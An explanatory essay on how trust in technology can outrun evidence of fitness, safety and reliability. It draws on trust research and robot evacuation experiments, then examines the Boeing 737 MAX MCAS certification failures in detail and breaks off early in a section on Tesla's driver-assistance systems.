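# Fragile and blind trust in technology: when adoption outruns assurance of fitness for purpose, safety and reliability

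## What trust in a technology rests on, and what assurance adds

Psychology, sociology, engineering and law all study trust in technology, each with its own vocabulary. The practical problem behind the research is that people and industries often come to rely on a technology before anyone has shown that it suits the job, is safe and works consistently. As use spreads and routines form around the technology, people stop worrying about the missing evidence. Good evidence may emerge later, but in other cases an accident or an outside test exposes a gap that was there from the start. This has happened in aviation, road transport, medicine and industry.

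Whether trust in a technology is sensible depends on its basis. Users may share values with the people responsible for the technology, and someone may enforce rules on those people. Or users may rely on the technology only because they have no other way to do the job. On an ordinary day these situations look the same to a bystander, because users operate the technology in the same way in both.

Rosa, for example, lives on the ninth floor of a block of flats and rides the lift several times a day. She has never seen its motor, brakes or maintenance log.

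### Trust and trustworthiness

The usual starting point is a definition from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something important to the truster, even if the truster cannot monitor or control it. Being vulnerable means having something to lose, and trust in this sense is a state of mind that comes before the risky act. The definition can be extended to machines such as lifts. Rosa trusts her lift because she is willing to stand in it over a nine-storey drop and expects it to stop level with her floor.

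Predictability is not enough for trust. Mayer and colleagues point out that a manager who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, which is why staff keep bad news to themselves. Technology can also fail predictably, as when a lift sticks between floors every Monday.

Trust is an attitude of the person who trusts, while trustworthiness is a property of the thing or person she trusts, and either can exist without the other. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, call a system trustworthy to a "contract" if it is capable of keeping it, where a contract is any specific thing that users expect of the system, written down or not. Using the term this way forces people to specify what they trust a system to do. Kroeger, in *What is trust in technology?*, likewise asks who trusts what, and in what respect. Surveys that ask whether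 people trust self-driving cars can miss that a respondent trusts the car to keep its driver safe but not to protect the driver's data.

Trust can also be correct by accident. For Jacovi and colleagues, trust is warranted only when the system's trustworthiness causes it. They propose testing this by measuring how much people trust the system, making the system worse or better, and measuring their trust again. Suppose the owner of Rosa's block lets the lift's brakes wear thin. If an inspector would notice and take down the certificate that Rosa reads by the door, her trust would fall, so it is warranted. If she trusts the lift because its doors are polished brass, worn brakes wouldn't change her trust, so it is unwarranted even when the brakes are perfect. An attractive interface can have the same effect in software, and Jacovi and colleagues cite a case in which the interface raised doctors'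 confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy.

Calibrated trust matches what a system can do in the conditions of use, so more trust is not always better. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, 2026) presents a guide to reading scores on a trust questionnaire, developed with survey data from 938 people who had watched short videos about facial recognition in policing or in payments. The guide treats "I trust it completely" as a warning sign, because excessive trust leads to misuse, just as distrust leads people to avoid a useful system. This is a premise of the guide, not a finding from the surveys, but it is reasonable because no system works in all conditions.

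### Machines and the people behind them

One objection is that trust applies only to people. Mayer and colleagues meant their definition for another party who seems to act with a will of its own. A lift has no will, so it can fail Rosa but not betray her. On this view, machines can be reliable or unreliable, but it is a category mistake to say we trust them.

Duenser and Douglas (2023), in *Who to Trust, How and Why*, answer the objection with a "duality of trust", in which the user relies on the machine and trusts its supplier. This concedes most of the objection, probably rightly. "Rosa trusts the lift" is shorthand. She relies on a motor and a set of brakes, and she trusts the owner to pay for repairs, the mechanic to make them and the inspector to check the lift. Spelling this out keeps attention on the people who would have to answer for a fault. Duenser and Douglas add that if users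 see an AI system as a moral agent, its developers gain a way to deny responsibility for it.

Jacovi and colleagues instead reserve the word "trust" for systems to which users attribute intentions, as many people do with AI, and would use "reliance" for the rest. In their usage, Rosa relies on her lift rather than trusting it. The choice of word matters little here, as long as we can always identify the people responsible for the machine and say what each of them is supposed to do.

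### Reliance and dependence

Reliance means acting on a technology's output, or leaving a task to it, whether or not one trusts it. A neighbour of Rosa's thinks the lift is dangerous but takes it when late for work, and so relies on it without trusting it. Kroeger complains that empirical studies often measure adoption and report it as trust, although people can adopt a technology they do not fully trust and decline one they do. Usage figures alone therefore don't show whether people trust a technology.

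Dependence is reliance that has become hard to end because the alternative, the skill or the choice is missing. Omar, who lives on the seventh floor and uses a wheelchair, has to take the lift even if he distrusts it. People who once had a choice can also become dependent without deciding to. Rosa can take the stairs today, but she will depend on the lift if the owner turns the stairwell into storage or she becomes unable to climb nine floors. Management researchers noticed this effect long before the arrival of AI. Mayer and colleagues list a lack of alternatives among the reasons people cooperate with someone they do not trust.

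With AI the dependence can be complete, because a person may have had no choice about its use. Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, argue that members of the public are mostly subject to AI rather than users of it. Banks, employers and agencies use it to help make decisions about them, often without their knowledge. Public distrust therefore will not reduce sales, and so will not push companies to do better.

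### Two grounds for trust

Suppose the owner lives on the eighth floor and rides the same lift, and the city sends an inspector every year who can shut it down. Rosa then has a reason to expect that someone will find a fault, someone will repair it, and someone will answer for any injury. Trust of this kind is grounded, which means it rests on values shared with those responsible for the technology and on rules that somebody enforces on them.

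Omar needs the lift more than Rosa does, but his need gives him no such reason to trust it, because needing a machine to work has no effect on whether it works. A supplier with thousands of captive users does have some incentive to serve them well, since it has a reputation to protect. But their captivity limits that incentive, because a bad reputation hurts a firm by driving customers away, and these customers can't leave.

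The psychologists Timothy Earle and Michael Siegrist, who study how the public judges risks, drew a related distinction between *trust*, which people place in those who seem to share their values, and *confidence*, which they place in those who have performed well before. Duenser and Douglas divide the grounds for trust further. Rational trust comes from weighing evidence such as past performance. Affinitive trust is closer to a feeling, and people don't extend it to a company whose values seem foreign to them. Procedural trust comes from rules that both sides accept as legitimate. People also vary in their general disposition to trust. These can conflict, so someone can dislike everything a company stands for and still use its product because it has worked so far or because their employer requires it.

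Past performance is the main evidence most people have about a technology. Rosa would be foolish to ignore several thousand uneventful rides in the lift. Those rides show that the lift copes with ordinary loads on ordinary days, but they don't show whether the emergency brake works, because the brake has never had to operate. A record covers only the conditions that have already come up, and people are often hurt when a condition arises for the first time.

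Rules fill that gap, if somebody enforces them. Rosa cannot inspect the brakes, but she does not need to if she has reason to trust the inspector. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) makes the same point about doctors and pilots. Confidence in a doctor rests partly on the profession, the hospital and the law behind both, and confidence in a pilot on the system that trains pilots and investigates incidents. Knowles and Richards base their model of public trust in AI on this idea. Drawing on the sociologist Anthony Giddens, they say that people trust an institution when they can see it working in several respects at once. It has norms and visibly punishes those who break them. Somebody has the power to impose those punishments and is also subject to checks. The institution also has recognisable signs, such as a doctor's white coat.

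Knowles and Richards' model is theoretical, and they did not test it on the public, but it has two practical implications. The first is that explaining how an AI system works does nothing for public trust and may harm it, because it implies that ordinary people should check the system themselves. The second is that announcing that a harmful system has been withdrawn should increase trust, because it shows that the controls work. The rival idea, that explanation and transparency build trust, also lacks firm evidence. Duenser and Douglas reviewed 172 papers on AI ethics principles that discussed trust. Of these, 108 discussed it in connection with transparency and explainability, but what experimental results they contained were unclear about when either one helps.

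An inspector can be wrong, or too close to the owner, and the approval of the Boeing 737 MAX airliner shows how badly misplaced trust in a regulator can be. Trust is grounded only if the rules work, and having rules does not show that they do.

### Fragile trust and blind trust

Trust without such grounds can go wrong by being either fragile or blind. These terms come from different literatures and have no standard joint definition, so this section uses working definitions. Fragile trust rests on little more than need or an untroubled record, so one failure can end it. Blind trust was not formed from evidence and does not change when evidence goes against it. Rosa's trust in the lift is fragile if she has only her uneventful rides to go on and gives up the lift for good the first time it drops half a metre. Her trust is blind if the lift drops half a metre every week and she still believes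 that it is sound.

The word "fragile" comes from *Fragile and resilient trust and their roles in economic exchange* (Ring, 1996), which deals with trust between trading partners. Roughly, fragile trust is guarded and calculating and lasts as long as the deal looks good, while resilient trust rests on belief in the other side's goodwill and can survive a disappointment. The working definition keeps Ring's distinction between trust that survives a setback and trust that does not, but applies it to a technology and the people responsible for it. It also counts need as one of the weak bases for trust.

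Taddeo's *Trusting Digital Technologies Correctly* describes people's trust in digital technologies as widespread and resilient. Taddeo treats delegation without supervision as the mark of trust, and argues that societies need a good deal of such trust because checking every output of every system would take more resources than the systems save. The danger is a habit of "trust and forget", in which people stop paying attention to the technology until something goes badly wrong. Taddeo's example is COMPAS, software that estimates for American courts how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend over two years, COMPAS had wrongly rated 45 percent of black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23 percent of white defendants.

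The contradiction is mostly one of wording. Taddeo means that people seldom reconsider their trust, while "fragile" means that little supports it. Trust can look resilient for years simply because nothing has tested it. In any case, Taddeo's remedy is the one that grounded trust calls for: transparency about where such systems are used, human oversight, and clear liability for designers, providers and users.

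"Blind trust" has at least two older meanings. Mayer and colleagues treat it as a personality trait, an extreme propensity to trust, seen in people who repeatedly trust where most others would not. The philosophers Fernando Flores and Robert Solomon place it on a scale of five kinds of trust, which *Survey of Trustworthy AI* (Wu, Li and Bouvry, 2023) summarises. *Simple* trust is that of a small child who has never thought of distrusting its parents. *Basic* trust covers things people take for granted, like physical safety in a peaceful society. *Blind* trust is stubborn, a form of self-deception. *Authentic* trust balances trust and distrust, with awareness of the risks, and *articulate* trust is spelt out in an agreement with means of enforcement.

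Trust is blind only when someone has seen contrary evidence and carries on as before. Someone who has never seen such evidence has simple trust, and may change her mind when she does. The working definition takes this distinction from Flores and Solomon but leaves out self-deception. Unlike Mayer and colleagues, it does not tie blind trust to a type of person, since ordinary people can trust blindly in some situations.

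### A robot in a smoke-filled corridor

*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment that shows this happening. Each participant followed a robot to a meeting room. According to Georgia Tech's account, *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), the robot was labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" and steered by a hidden researcher. It guided half of the participants properly and the other half badly, for instance by entering the wrong room and circling twice before reaching the right one. No participant knew the real purpose of the study. While participants filled in a survey about robots and read a magazine article behind a closed door, the team filled the hallway with artificial smoke and set off the alarm. When the participants opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now lit up in red, with white arms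 pointing to an exit at the back of the building. The doorway they had come in through was in another direction and had exit signs on it.

All 26 participants followed the robot, including the half who had seen it make mistakes a few minutes earlier. The researchers had expected those people to ignore it. Smaller trials with other kinds of failure brought the number of volunteers to 42. In some, an experimenter told people that the robot had broken down. In others, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave by the door they had entered by.

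By the test that Jacovi and colleagues later proposed, this is a clear case of unwarranted trust, because the number of people who followed the robot did not change when the researchers changed how well it performed. It is also an example of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. However, the experiment measured reliance, which is a behaviour, and someone in a smoky corridor might follow the only guide in sight without trusting it. The sample was also small and consisted mostly of college students. The researchers suspected that volunteers under time pressure came to see the robot as an authority figure. *The Development of Overtrust* adds another possible explanation, diffusion of responsibility, in which people in danger hand the decision to something else.

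The same laboratory had earlier found nearly the reverse. *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette and Wagner, 2015) reported a significant loss of trust after a single robot failure in a navigation task, as happens when trust is fragile. The results of a later virtual experiment fell between these two. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) describes this experiment, in which remote participants chose whether to follow a robot after an alarm. Some had seen it make a mistake beforehand, and some saw a crowd running the other way. The robot either led them to the exit or stood still and directed them to the next robot.

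| What the participant had seen | Followed a robot that led the way | Followed a robot that pointed to the next one |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| Earlier mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No mistake, crowd fleeing the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Earlier mistake and crowd | under 12% | 3% |

Here fewer people followed the robot after it had made a mistake, though seeing other people run in the opposite direction had a larger effect. The physical danger, or at least the appearance of it, may explain why an earlier mistake deterred nobody in the real corridor. But the studies differ in many other ways, and Wagner reports only mixed success in confirming simulated results with physical robots. They still suggest that the same sort of person can have fragile trust in a machine at a desk and blind trust in one during an emergency.

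### Fitness for purpose, safety and reliability

Saying that a technology "works" can mean that it is fit for purpose, safe or reliable, and people often mistake evidence of one for evidence of the others. A system is fit for purpose if it does the job it is used for, with the people and in the conditions where it is used. Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm. Reliability is the probability that a system performs as required for a stated time under stated conditions.

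Rosa's lift is reliable, because it starts every time anyone presses the button, and safe, because it has sound brakes and gentle doors. But it is too short for a stretcher, so when someone on the ninth floor has a stroke, the ambulance crew has to carry the patient down the stairs. The lift is unfit for that job, however well it is maintained. More testing of the motor would not have revealed this, because the problem is a mismatch between the lift and what people need from it.

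Safety and reliability do not always go together. A lift that halts at the slightest vibration may be very safe but very unreliable. A lift whose doors always close after two seconds, as its specification requires, is reliable but dangerous for anyone with a walking frame. Reliability is always relative to a requirement, and the requirement itself can be wrong. Safety also depends on a judgement about which risks are acceptable, and the people who make that judgement are not always the ones exposed to the risks.

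### Assurance and the assurance case

Assurance is the work of collecting, judging and communicating evidence so that confidence in a system is justified. The result of a lift's brake test, for example, can't support anyone's trust if nobody competent has judged whether it was the right test and nobody who depends on the lift can learn the result.

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets stated claims in a stated setting. When the claims concern safety the usual name is a safety case. A small one for the lift might look like this:

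- **Claim:** residents can ride this lift, up to six at a time and outside a fire, without unacceptable risk of harm.
  - The car cannot fall. *Evidence:* a brake test at full load, and the inspector's record of the cables.
  - The doors cannot injure anyone. *Evidence:* measurements of closing force, including trials with slow walkers.
  - Nobody stays trapped for long. *Evidence:* the repair firm's log of call-outs and arrival times.

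Laying out the argument in this way lets a critic challenge specific evidence. For example, the brake test may have used an empty car, or the call-out log may cover only weekdays. Anyone who wants to use the lift during a fire or to carry a stretcher can also see that the argument does not cover those uses.

How far test results justify trust depends largely on whether the tests resemble real use. Jacovi and colleagues argue that trusting an AI model after watching it perform means trusting the evaluation, and that this trust is warranted only if the test cases match the cases the model will handle later. They list three sources of such evidence, each with a weakness. Expert opinion helps laypeople, but they have to decide which experts to believe. Data from actual use is realistic, but nobody controls which situations it includes. Test sets can check a particular claim, such as equal accuracy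 across racial groups, but they represent real cases imperfectly. A partial remedy is external validation, which means testing a model on data from places that had no part in building it, preferably by people independent of its maker. Industries such as shipping are developing methods to keep collecting evidence after a system goes into use.

People disagree about how much of this must exist before use begins. Wagner argues that developers of evacuation robots should first show that the robot will do no harm, and that "better than nothing" does not justify deploying an untested one. The counterargument is that delay also harms people if the technology would have saved them. But that argument requires an estimate of how well the technology works, which nobody has if it hasn't been tested. The 2016 experiment strengthens Wagner's position because it suggests that users in an emergency will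 not do the checks that the developer skipped.

### Whether liability produces trust

*Liability's Blind Spot*, a law article about AI in healthcare, argues that making hospitals or developers liable for harm cannot create trust. At best, liability gives them a reason to make their systems safer, and so more trustworthy in one respect, but patients may not notice. For example, a passenger who knows a car is defective will not trust it any more just because someone will certainly have to pay if it crashes. Liability may even reduce trust, because insisting on one's rights signals suspicion, lawsuits publicize failures, and patients may come to suspect that the system was designed more to protect its maker from legal risk than to give them the best care. The article favors certification, together with the "just culture" of aviation, where investigators look for causes before assigning blame.

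The distinction is sound, and Duenser and Douglas likewise note that controls can make good conduct look like mere compliance. The conclusion is less persuasive because it assumes that the goal is more trust, when the sensible goal is calibrated trust. The passenger in the defective car is right not to trust it, and a legal regime that led her to trust it would be a bad one. The article's preferred remedies are also less different from liability than they appear. Certification, by the article's own account, attests only to trustworthiness, and a just culture needs investigators with real authority and someone who acts on what they find.

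Liability has a serious limit in its timing. DeBardeleben argues that it reaches an AI system only through the organisation that deploys it, so it takes effect mainly after the damage unless it leads to preventive controls and reviewable records beforehand. Rosa's right to sue the owner helps her somewhat after a fall, but it helps her much more if the prospect of being sued made the owner test the brakes.

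## The Boeing 737 MAX: trust in a regulator's approval

Rosa trusts her lift because an inspector checks it, and airlines, pilots and passengers trusted the Boeing 737 MAX for much the same reason. The MAX is the fourth generation of a jet that the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), first approved in 1967. The FAA certified the new version in March 2017, and airlines began flying it that May. Foreign regulators largely accept the work of the authority in the country that builds an aircraft, an arrangement known as mutual recognition, so the FAA's approval counted far beyond the United States. Within two years of the MAX entering service, two nearly new aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software that most pilots had never heard of pushed the nose down.

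Trust in the FAA's approval appeared grounded, since the rules were detailed and the FAA had the power to enforce them. The safety record was also good. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) reports a worldwide rate of one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years. The report is by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel that the FAA convened after the 737 MAX crashes, with members from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, including those of China, the European Union and Indonesia. The other main inquiry, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), drew on about 600,000 pages of records. Democratic staff wrote it, and its language is much harsher than the panel's, but the two reports agree on most of the technical facts.

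### How MCAS worked

The MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, the 737 Next Generation, and they sit in a different position. This gave the nose a tendency to pitch up in some conditions. Boeing's solution was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, a function in the flight control computer. It worked without any command from the pilots:

1. MCAS read the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, from one of the two sensors on the sides of the fuselage.
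2. If the angle was too high, MCAS turned the horizontal stabiliser, a movable surface at the tail, by 0.27 degrees per second. This pushed the nose down.
3. If the pilots trimmed the nose back up and the reading was still high, MCAS reset and pushed again.

MCAS made the aircraft handle as the rules required when the sensor reading was correct, but if the sensor stuck on a high reading, MCAS would repeatedly push the nose down even when the aircraft was climbing normally. The *Preliminary Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* lists the reliance on a single sensor and the repeated commands as its first two safety issues.

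MCAS depended on one sensor partly because Boeing built it into the 737's existing speed trim system, which ran on a single channel, and did not add a comparison between the two sensors. The FAA's Changed Product Rule for updated aircraft then drew attention away from the problem, because it requires a manufacturer to show compliance only for the parts it changes and the parts that those changes affect. The sensors were the same as on the older 737, so nobody had to reassess them, even though new software could now move the tail based on their readings. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the rule also cover areas "affecting a change".

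Boeing's risk calculations made the design look safer than it was. Boeing rated one MCAS failure as "hazardous", so its probability could be no higher than one in ten million. To meet that limit, Boeing multiplied the probability of the system failing by one in a thousand, the assumed chance that the aircraft would be in a particular part of its range of speeds and manoeuvres at the time. The system could therefore fail as often as once in ten thousand times and still pass. The panel thought the one-in-a-thousand figure was meant for choosing test flights, not for this kind of calculation.

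Boeing also studied only the worst sensor failure, in which one sensor stops working and the other gives false readings. It had already rated that combination as catastrophic and extremely improbable, so it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. It did not examine a false reading from a single sensor, which seemed less severe but was far more likely and, with MCAS installed, could cause a crash.

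### How its authority grew

Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. During flight tests, the company found that the aircraft also behaved unacceptably near a stall at low speed. In March 2016 two senior managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabiliser further at low speeds. The panel's chair, Christopher Hart, said the change took MCAS from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system".

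The panel found that the safety analysis stopped at Revision C of the software requirements, which applied only at high speed. Revision D added low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. Boeing reasoned that high speed was the critical case, so adding low speeds needed no new assessment. It also concluded that several false activations were no worse than one, because the crew would return the aircraft to level trim after each.

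Michael Teal, the chief project engineer and one of the two managers who approved the redesign, told House investigators that he had not known at the time that MCAS used a single sensor or could activate repeatedly. He said he had relied on the advice of the programme's engineers.

### The four-second assumption

If MCAS activated by mistake, Boeing counted on the pilots to stop it. It assumed that they would need one second to recognise the problem and three to react, and that the stabiliser would move a little over one degree in those four seconds. The four-second figure came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault is coming. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no study that supported it, and traced the three-second reaction time to guidance from 1968, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. NASA researchers had found that working airline pilots took substantially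 longer, even with events they expected.

Boeing had contrary evidence of its own from November 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and described the result as "catastrophic". At least six internal Boeing documents included the finding between 2015 and 2018. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, there is no evidence that Boeing shared the finding with the FAA, airlines or pilots, and Boeing said no rule required it to.

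A real failure was also likely to be more confusing than a simulated one. A false angle-of-attack reading sets off other warnings, such as those for airspeed and altitude, and pilots have to make sense of them while the nose is dropping. Boeing's analysis did not adequately account for these warnings.

### Boeing staff acting for the FAA

The FAA has too few people to check every part of an airliner, so it delegates some of this work, as most aviation authorities do. Under its Organization Designation Authorization programme, Boeing employees decide on the FAA's behalf whether a design complies with the rules. For the MAX, the FAA initially delegated the acceptance of about 40 percent of the certification plans. It delegated more as the project went on, including safety documents on MCAS it had first kept. Boeing's delegated organisation had about 1,500 people. The FAA office overseeing it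 covered every Boeing airliner with 45 people, of whom 24 were engineers.

The panel objected that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge it independently. Boeing had spread its description of the system over several documents and briefed separate groups within the FAA, so hardly anyone there had a complete account of it. The panel said that delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator stays involved, and it believed that more FAA involvement in this case would probably have led to a safer design. This cannot be proved, but the panel included FAA staff, who had little reason to exaggerate their own agency's failure.

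In 2015 one of the delegates asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016 a delegate raised concerns about both faulty readings and repeated activation, the two problems that later brought down the aircraft. Colleagues discounted these concerns, and the delegate did not take them to the FAA. Boeing's procedures required delegates to try to settle such questions inside the company first. In an internal survey that year, 39 percent of the delegates who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

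### What Boeing had to gain from saying little

Boeing was competing with the Airbus A320neo and promised customers that pilots of the older 737 could move to the MAX without simulator training. Under its contract with Southwest Airlines, Boeing would owe a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required that training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the discounts would have totaled at least $391 million if it had exercised every option.

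The promise affected what Boeing told the FAA. Minutes of a June 2013 meeting record a warning that emphasising MCAS as a new function might mean "a greater certification and training impact". Staff therefore planned to describe it as an addition to the speed trim system, and one of the delegates agreed. In March 2016, hours after the managers approved the more powerful MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA officials who agreed learned of the redesign only after the first crash. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not determine whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

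In August 2016 the FAA provisionally accepted computer-based training, which it estimated would take about two hours. Some foreign airlines asked Boeing about simulator training anyway. Boeing's chief technical pilot opposed simulator training and persuaded one of the airlines not to pursue it.

The MAX was also supposed to alert pilots when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but the alert did not work on more than 80 percent of the fleet. Boeing discovered this in August 2017, planned to fix it in 2020, and told neither the FAA nor its customers until after the first crash. The FAA did not consider the alert necessary for safety, but it was part of the design the agency had approved, so airlines were flying about 200 aircraft that did not match their certificate.

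### The crashes and the groundings

On 28 October 2018 a newly fitted sensor gave false readings on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta, and MCAS began pushing the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to cut the electrical power to the stabiliser. They landed safely, but the captain's log entry did not mention that they had cut the power. The next day a different crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

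The FAA and Boeing both issued advisories within days, but neither named MCAS, which the FAA had deleted from a draft. In December the agency estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. A sensor had failed again, and MCAS had activated four times.

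China grounded the MAX on 11 March, the European Union on 12 March and Canada on 13 March. The FAA followed later on the 13th, when the United States was the last major country still flying it.

Some people blamed the airlines and their crews. The case against Lion Air's maintenance has some substance, because photographs that supposedly documented the sensor repair showed a different aircraft, but the Ethiopian aircraft had no known faults before takeoff. The case against the pilots is weaker, because both captains had more than 5,000 hours on 737s and the manual did not disclose that MCAS existed. Whether or not the criticism is fair, airliners have to stay safe after a bad repair and with an average crew, which is why the rules require backup systems.

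### The replies of Boeing and the FAA

Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification had complied with the regulations. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that they had followed the existing rules in treating the MAX as an update of the 737, but it questioned compliance elsewhere, for example in how Boeing had demonstrated the aircraft's behaviour in a stall. After the first crash, Boeing still defended leaving MCAS out of the training material, on the grounds that it did not affect pilots' knowledge or flight safety. Boeing blamed its software supplier for the broken alert, but Boeing had tested the software itself in 2015 without noticing the problem.

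The FAA said it did not ground the aircraft after the first crash because it lacked the data to justify doing so. The decision was not absurd, since the agency's December estimate assumed that nobody would fix MCAS, and a fix was on the way. But it depended on no other sensor failing in the meantime. Daniel Elwell, then the agency's acting head, later conceded that Boeing and the FAA should have classed MCAS as safety-critical.

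If the 737 MAX's certification followed the rules, that is only a limited defence of the FAA, because it means that following the rules was not enough to make an aircraft safe and that airlines relied on the certificate more than they should have. The House committee stated this conclusion strongly, and the international panel did so in milder terms.

### Trust between regulators

Before the crashes, European and Canadian regulators carried out their own reviews of the MAX rather than relying entirely on the FAA. The European authority recommended that Boeing submit its analysis of single and multiple failures as part of the certification, but the analysis remained an internal Boeing document. This points to a weakness in mutual recognition. If regulators all work from the same incomplete file, they are likely to miss the same things, which makes their approvals less independent than they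 appear.

When regulators abroad grounded the MAX in March 2019, they broke with the custom of following the FAA. *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval*, an article on AviationPros, called the panel's findings a blow to the agency's "long-established primacy" among regulators. In September 2020, authorities from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union met in London to review Boeing's proposed pilot training, as Good Morning America (2020) reported. The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again that November. The European authority waited until January 2021 and added its own conditions. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the aircraft until January 2023.

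Trust in the FAA was therefore more fragile than it had looked, but it was not blind, because the other regulators changed their behaviour when the evidence changed. They kept working with the agency, and mutual recognition continued with more checking.

### The 2020 law and delegation in 2026

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Its main provisions correspond closely to what had gone wrong with the MAX.

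| Failure in the MAX programme | What the 2020 law requires |
|---|---|
| The FAA did not know how MCAS had changed | Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including on systems that can move the aircraft without a pilot's command, and must report later changes |
| Nobody validated the four-second assumption | The FAA must validate assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates findings on critical design features |
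| Delegates felt pressure and kept concerns inside Boeing | The FAA approves new delegates, who may contact it directly, and companies may not interfere with their work |
| The MAX lacked a modern system for ranking cockpit warnings | After two years, the FAA may not certify new airliners without one |

In December 2022, Congress exempted two further versions, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, from the last provision, as Boeing had not finished certifying them when the two years ran out. In return, it required Boeing to give the whole MAX fleet an additional, computed measure of angle of attack and a way for pilots to silence false stall warnings. These requirements took effect when the MAX 10 was approved in October 2026. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the approval came after years of delays.

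The FAA has also been returning some powers to Boeing. In 2019 it took away the company's authority to issue airworthiness certificates for individual MAX aircraft, and in 2022 it did the same for the larger 787. *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes* (Shepardson, 2026) describes the trial the FAA ran before giving this authority back. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternate weeks. Over eight months the FAA saw comparable production quality whichever of them issued the certificates, and in July 2026 it restored Boeing's authority in full. It said its inspections and audits would continue.

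This was a sensible experiment, and better evidence than a promise to improve. Boeing knew it was being compared, so its inspectors may have been unusually careful. A more important limitation is that these certificates confirm only that a particular aircraft matches the approved design. The mid-air blowout of a panel from a new Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in January 2024 showed why that check matters. But MCAS was a fault in the design itself, so even a perfectly built aircraft would have had it. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether Boeing's staff can safely judge new designs on the FAA's behalf.

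### What a certificate needs to justify trust

Jacovi and colleagues' test for warranted trust is to make a system worse and see whether trust in it falls. Boeing unintentionally ran a version of this test in 2016 when it gave MCAS more power over the aircraft. The FAA approved the MAX without a new safety analysis of the change. Airlines had good reason to trust the FAA in general, but its approval of the MAX did not depend on whether MCAS was safe.

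Ending delegation would make approval more independent, but it would be expensive, and much of the expertise would still be at Boeing. A more realistic minimum is for people outside the company to examine each critical function as a whole, including the sensors that feed it and the pilots who must handle its failures. They need the knowledge to challenge the manufacturer's assumptions and the authority to delay the aircraft. Staff who act for the regulator also need to be able to raise concerns with it directly without risking their careers.

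Disclosure has to include unfavourable results, such as the ten-second simulator test, and any change the manufacturer makes after the safety analysis. This need not have overloaded the FAA's office of 45 people. The FAA struggled partly because information about MCAS arrived in fragments, and the panel's members recommended that it refuse such scattered descriptions. A single up-to-date account of what MCAS did, what it relied on and what would happen if it failed would have meant less reading.

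Pilots need much of the same information, because the safety case for the MAX depended on them. Boeing counted on crews to stop a malfunction within four seconds but kept the system out of their manual. A regulator that accepts human action as a safeguard should check that the people responsible know about the task and can do it in the time allowed. It should test this with ordinary airline pilots who aren't warned about the malfunction.

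## Tesla's driver assistance: trust learned from uneventful driving

Unlike passengers who boarded a 737 MAX, American Tesla owners who switch on driver assistance have no regulator's approval to trust. Carmakers in the United States certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) generally steps in later, when it suspects a defect. Owners rely instead on their own experience. If the car drove well yesterday and the day before, they expect it to drive well today.

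Uneventful use is a sensible basis for trusting most machines, but a poor one for trusting a machine that nearly always works unaided and then, without warning, needs a person to step in.

### What the driver still has to do

Autopilot, the older of Tesla's two systems, combines a cruise control that adjusts the car's speed to the vehicle in front with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane (NHTSA, *Autopilot System Driver Controls*, 2024). Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also follows a route through city streets, turning and changing lanes. Tesla says FSD can drive owners "almost anywhere with your active supervision" (quoted in Tesla North, *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims*, 2025).

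Both are Level 2 systems on the car industry's 0-to-5 scale of automation. At Level 2, the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road throughout and be ready to take over at any moment (Dong, Cappuccio and colleagues, 2023, *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet*). At Level 3, the driver may look away until the car asks for help. An FSD car that crosses a whole city unaided is still at Level 2, because the driver is supposed to watch the road the whole way.

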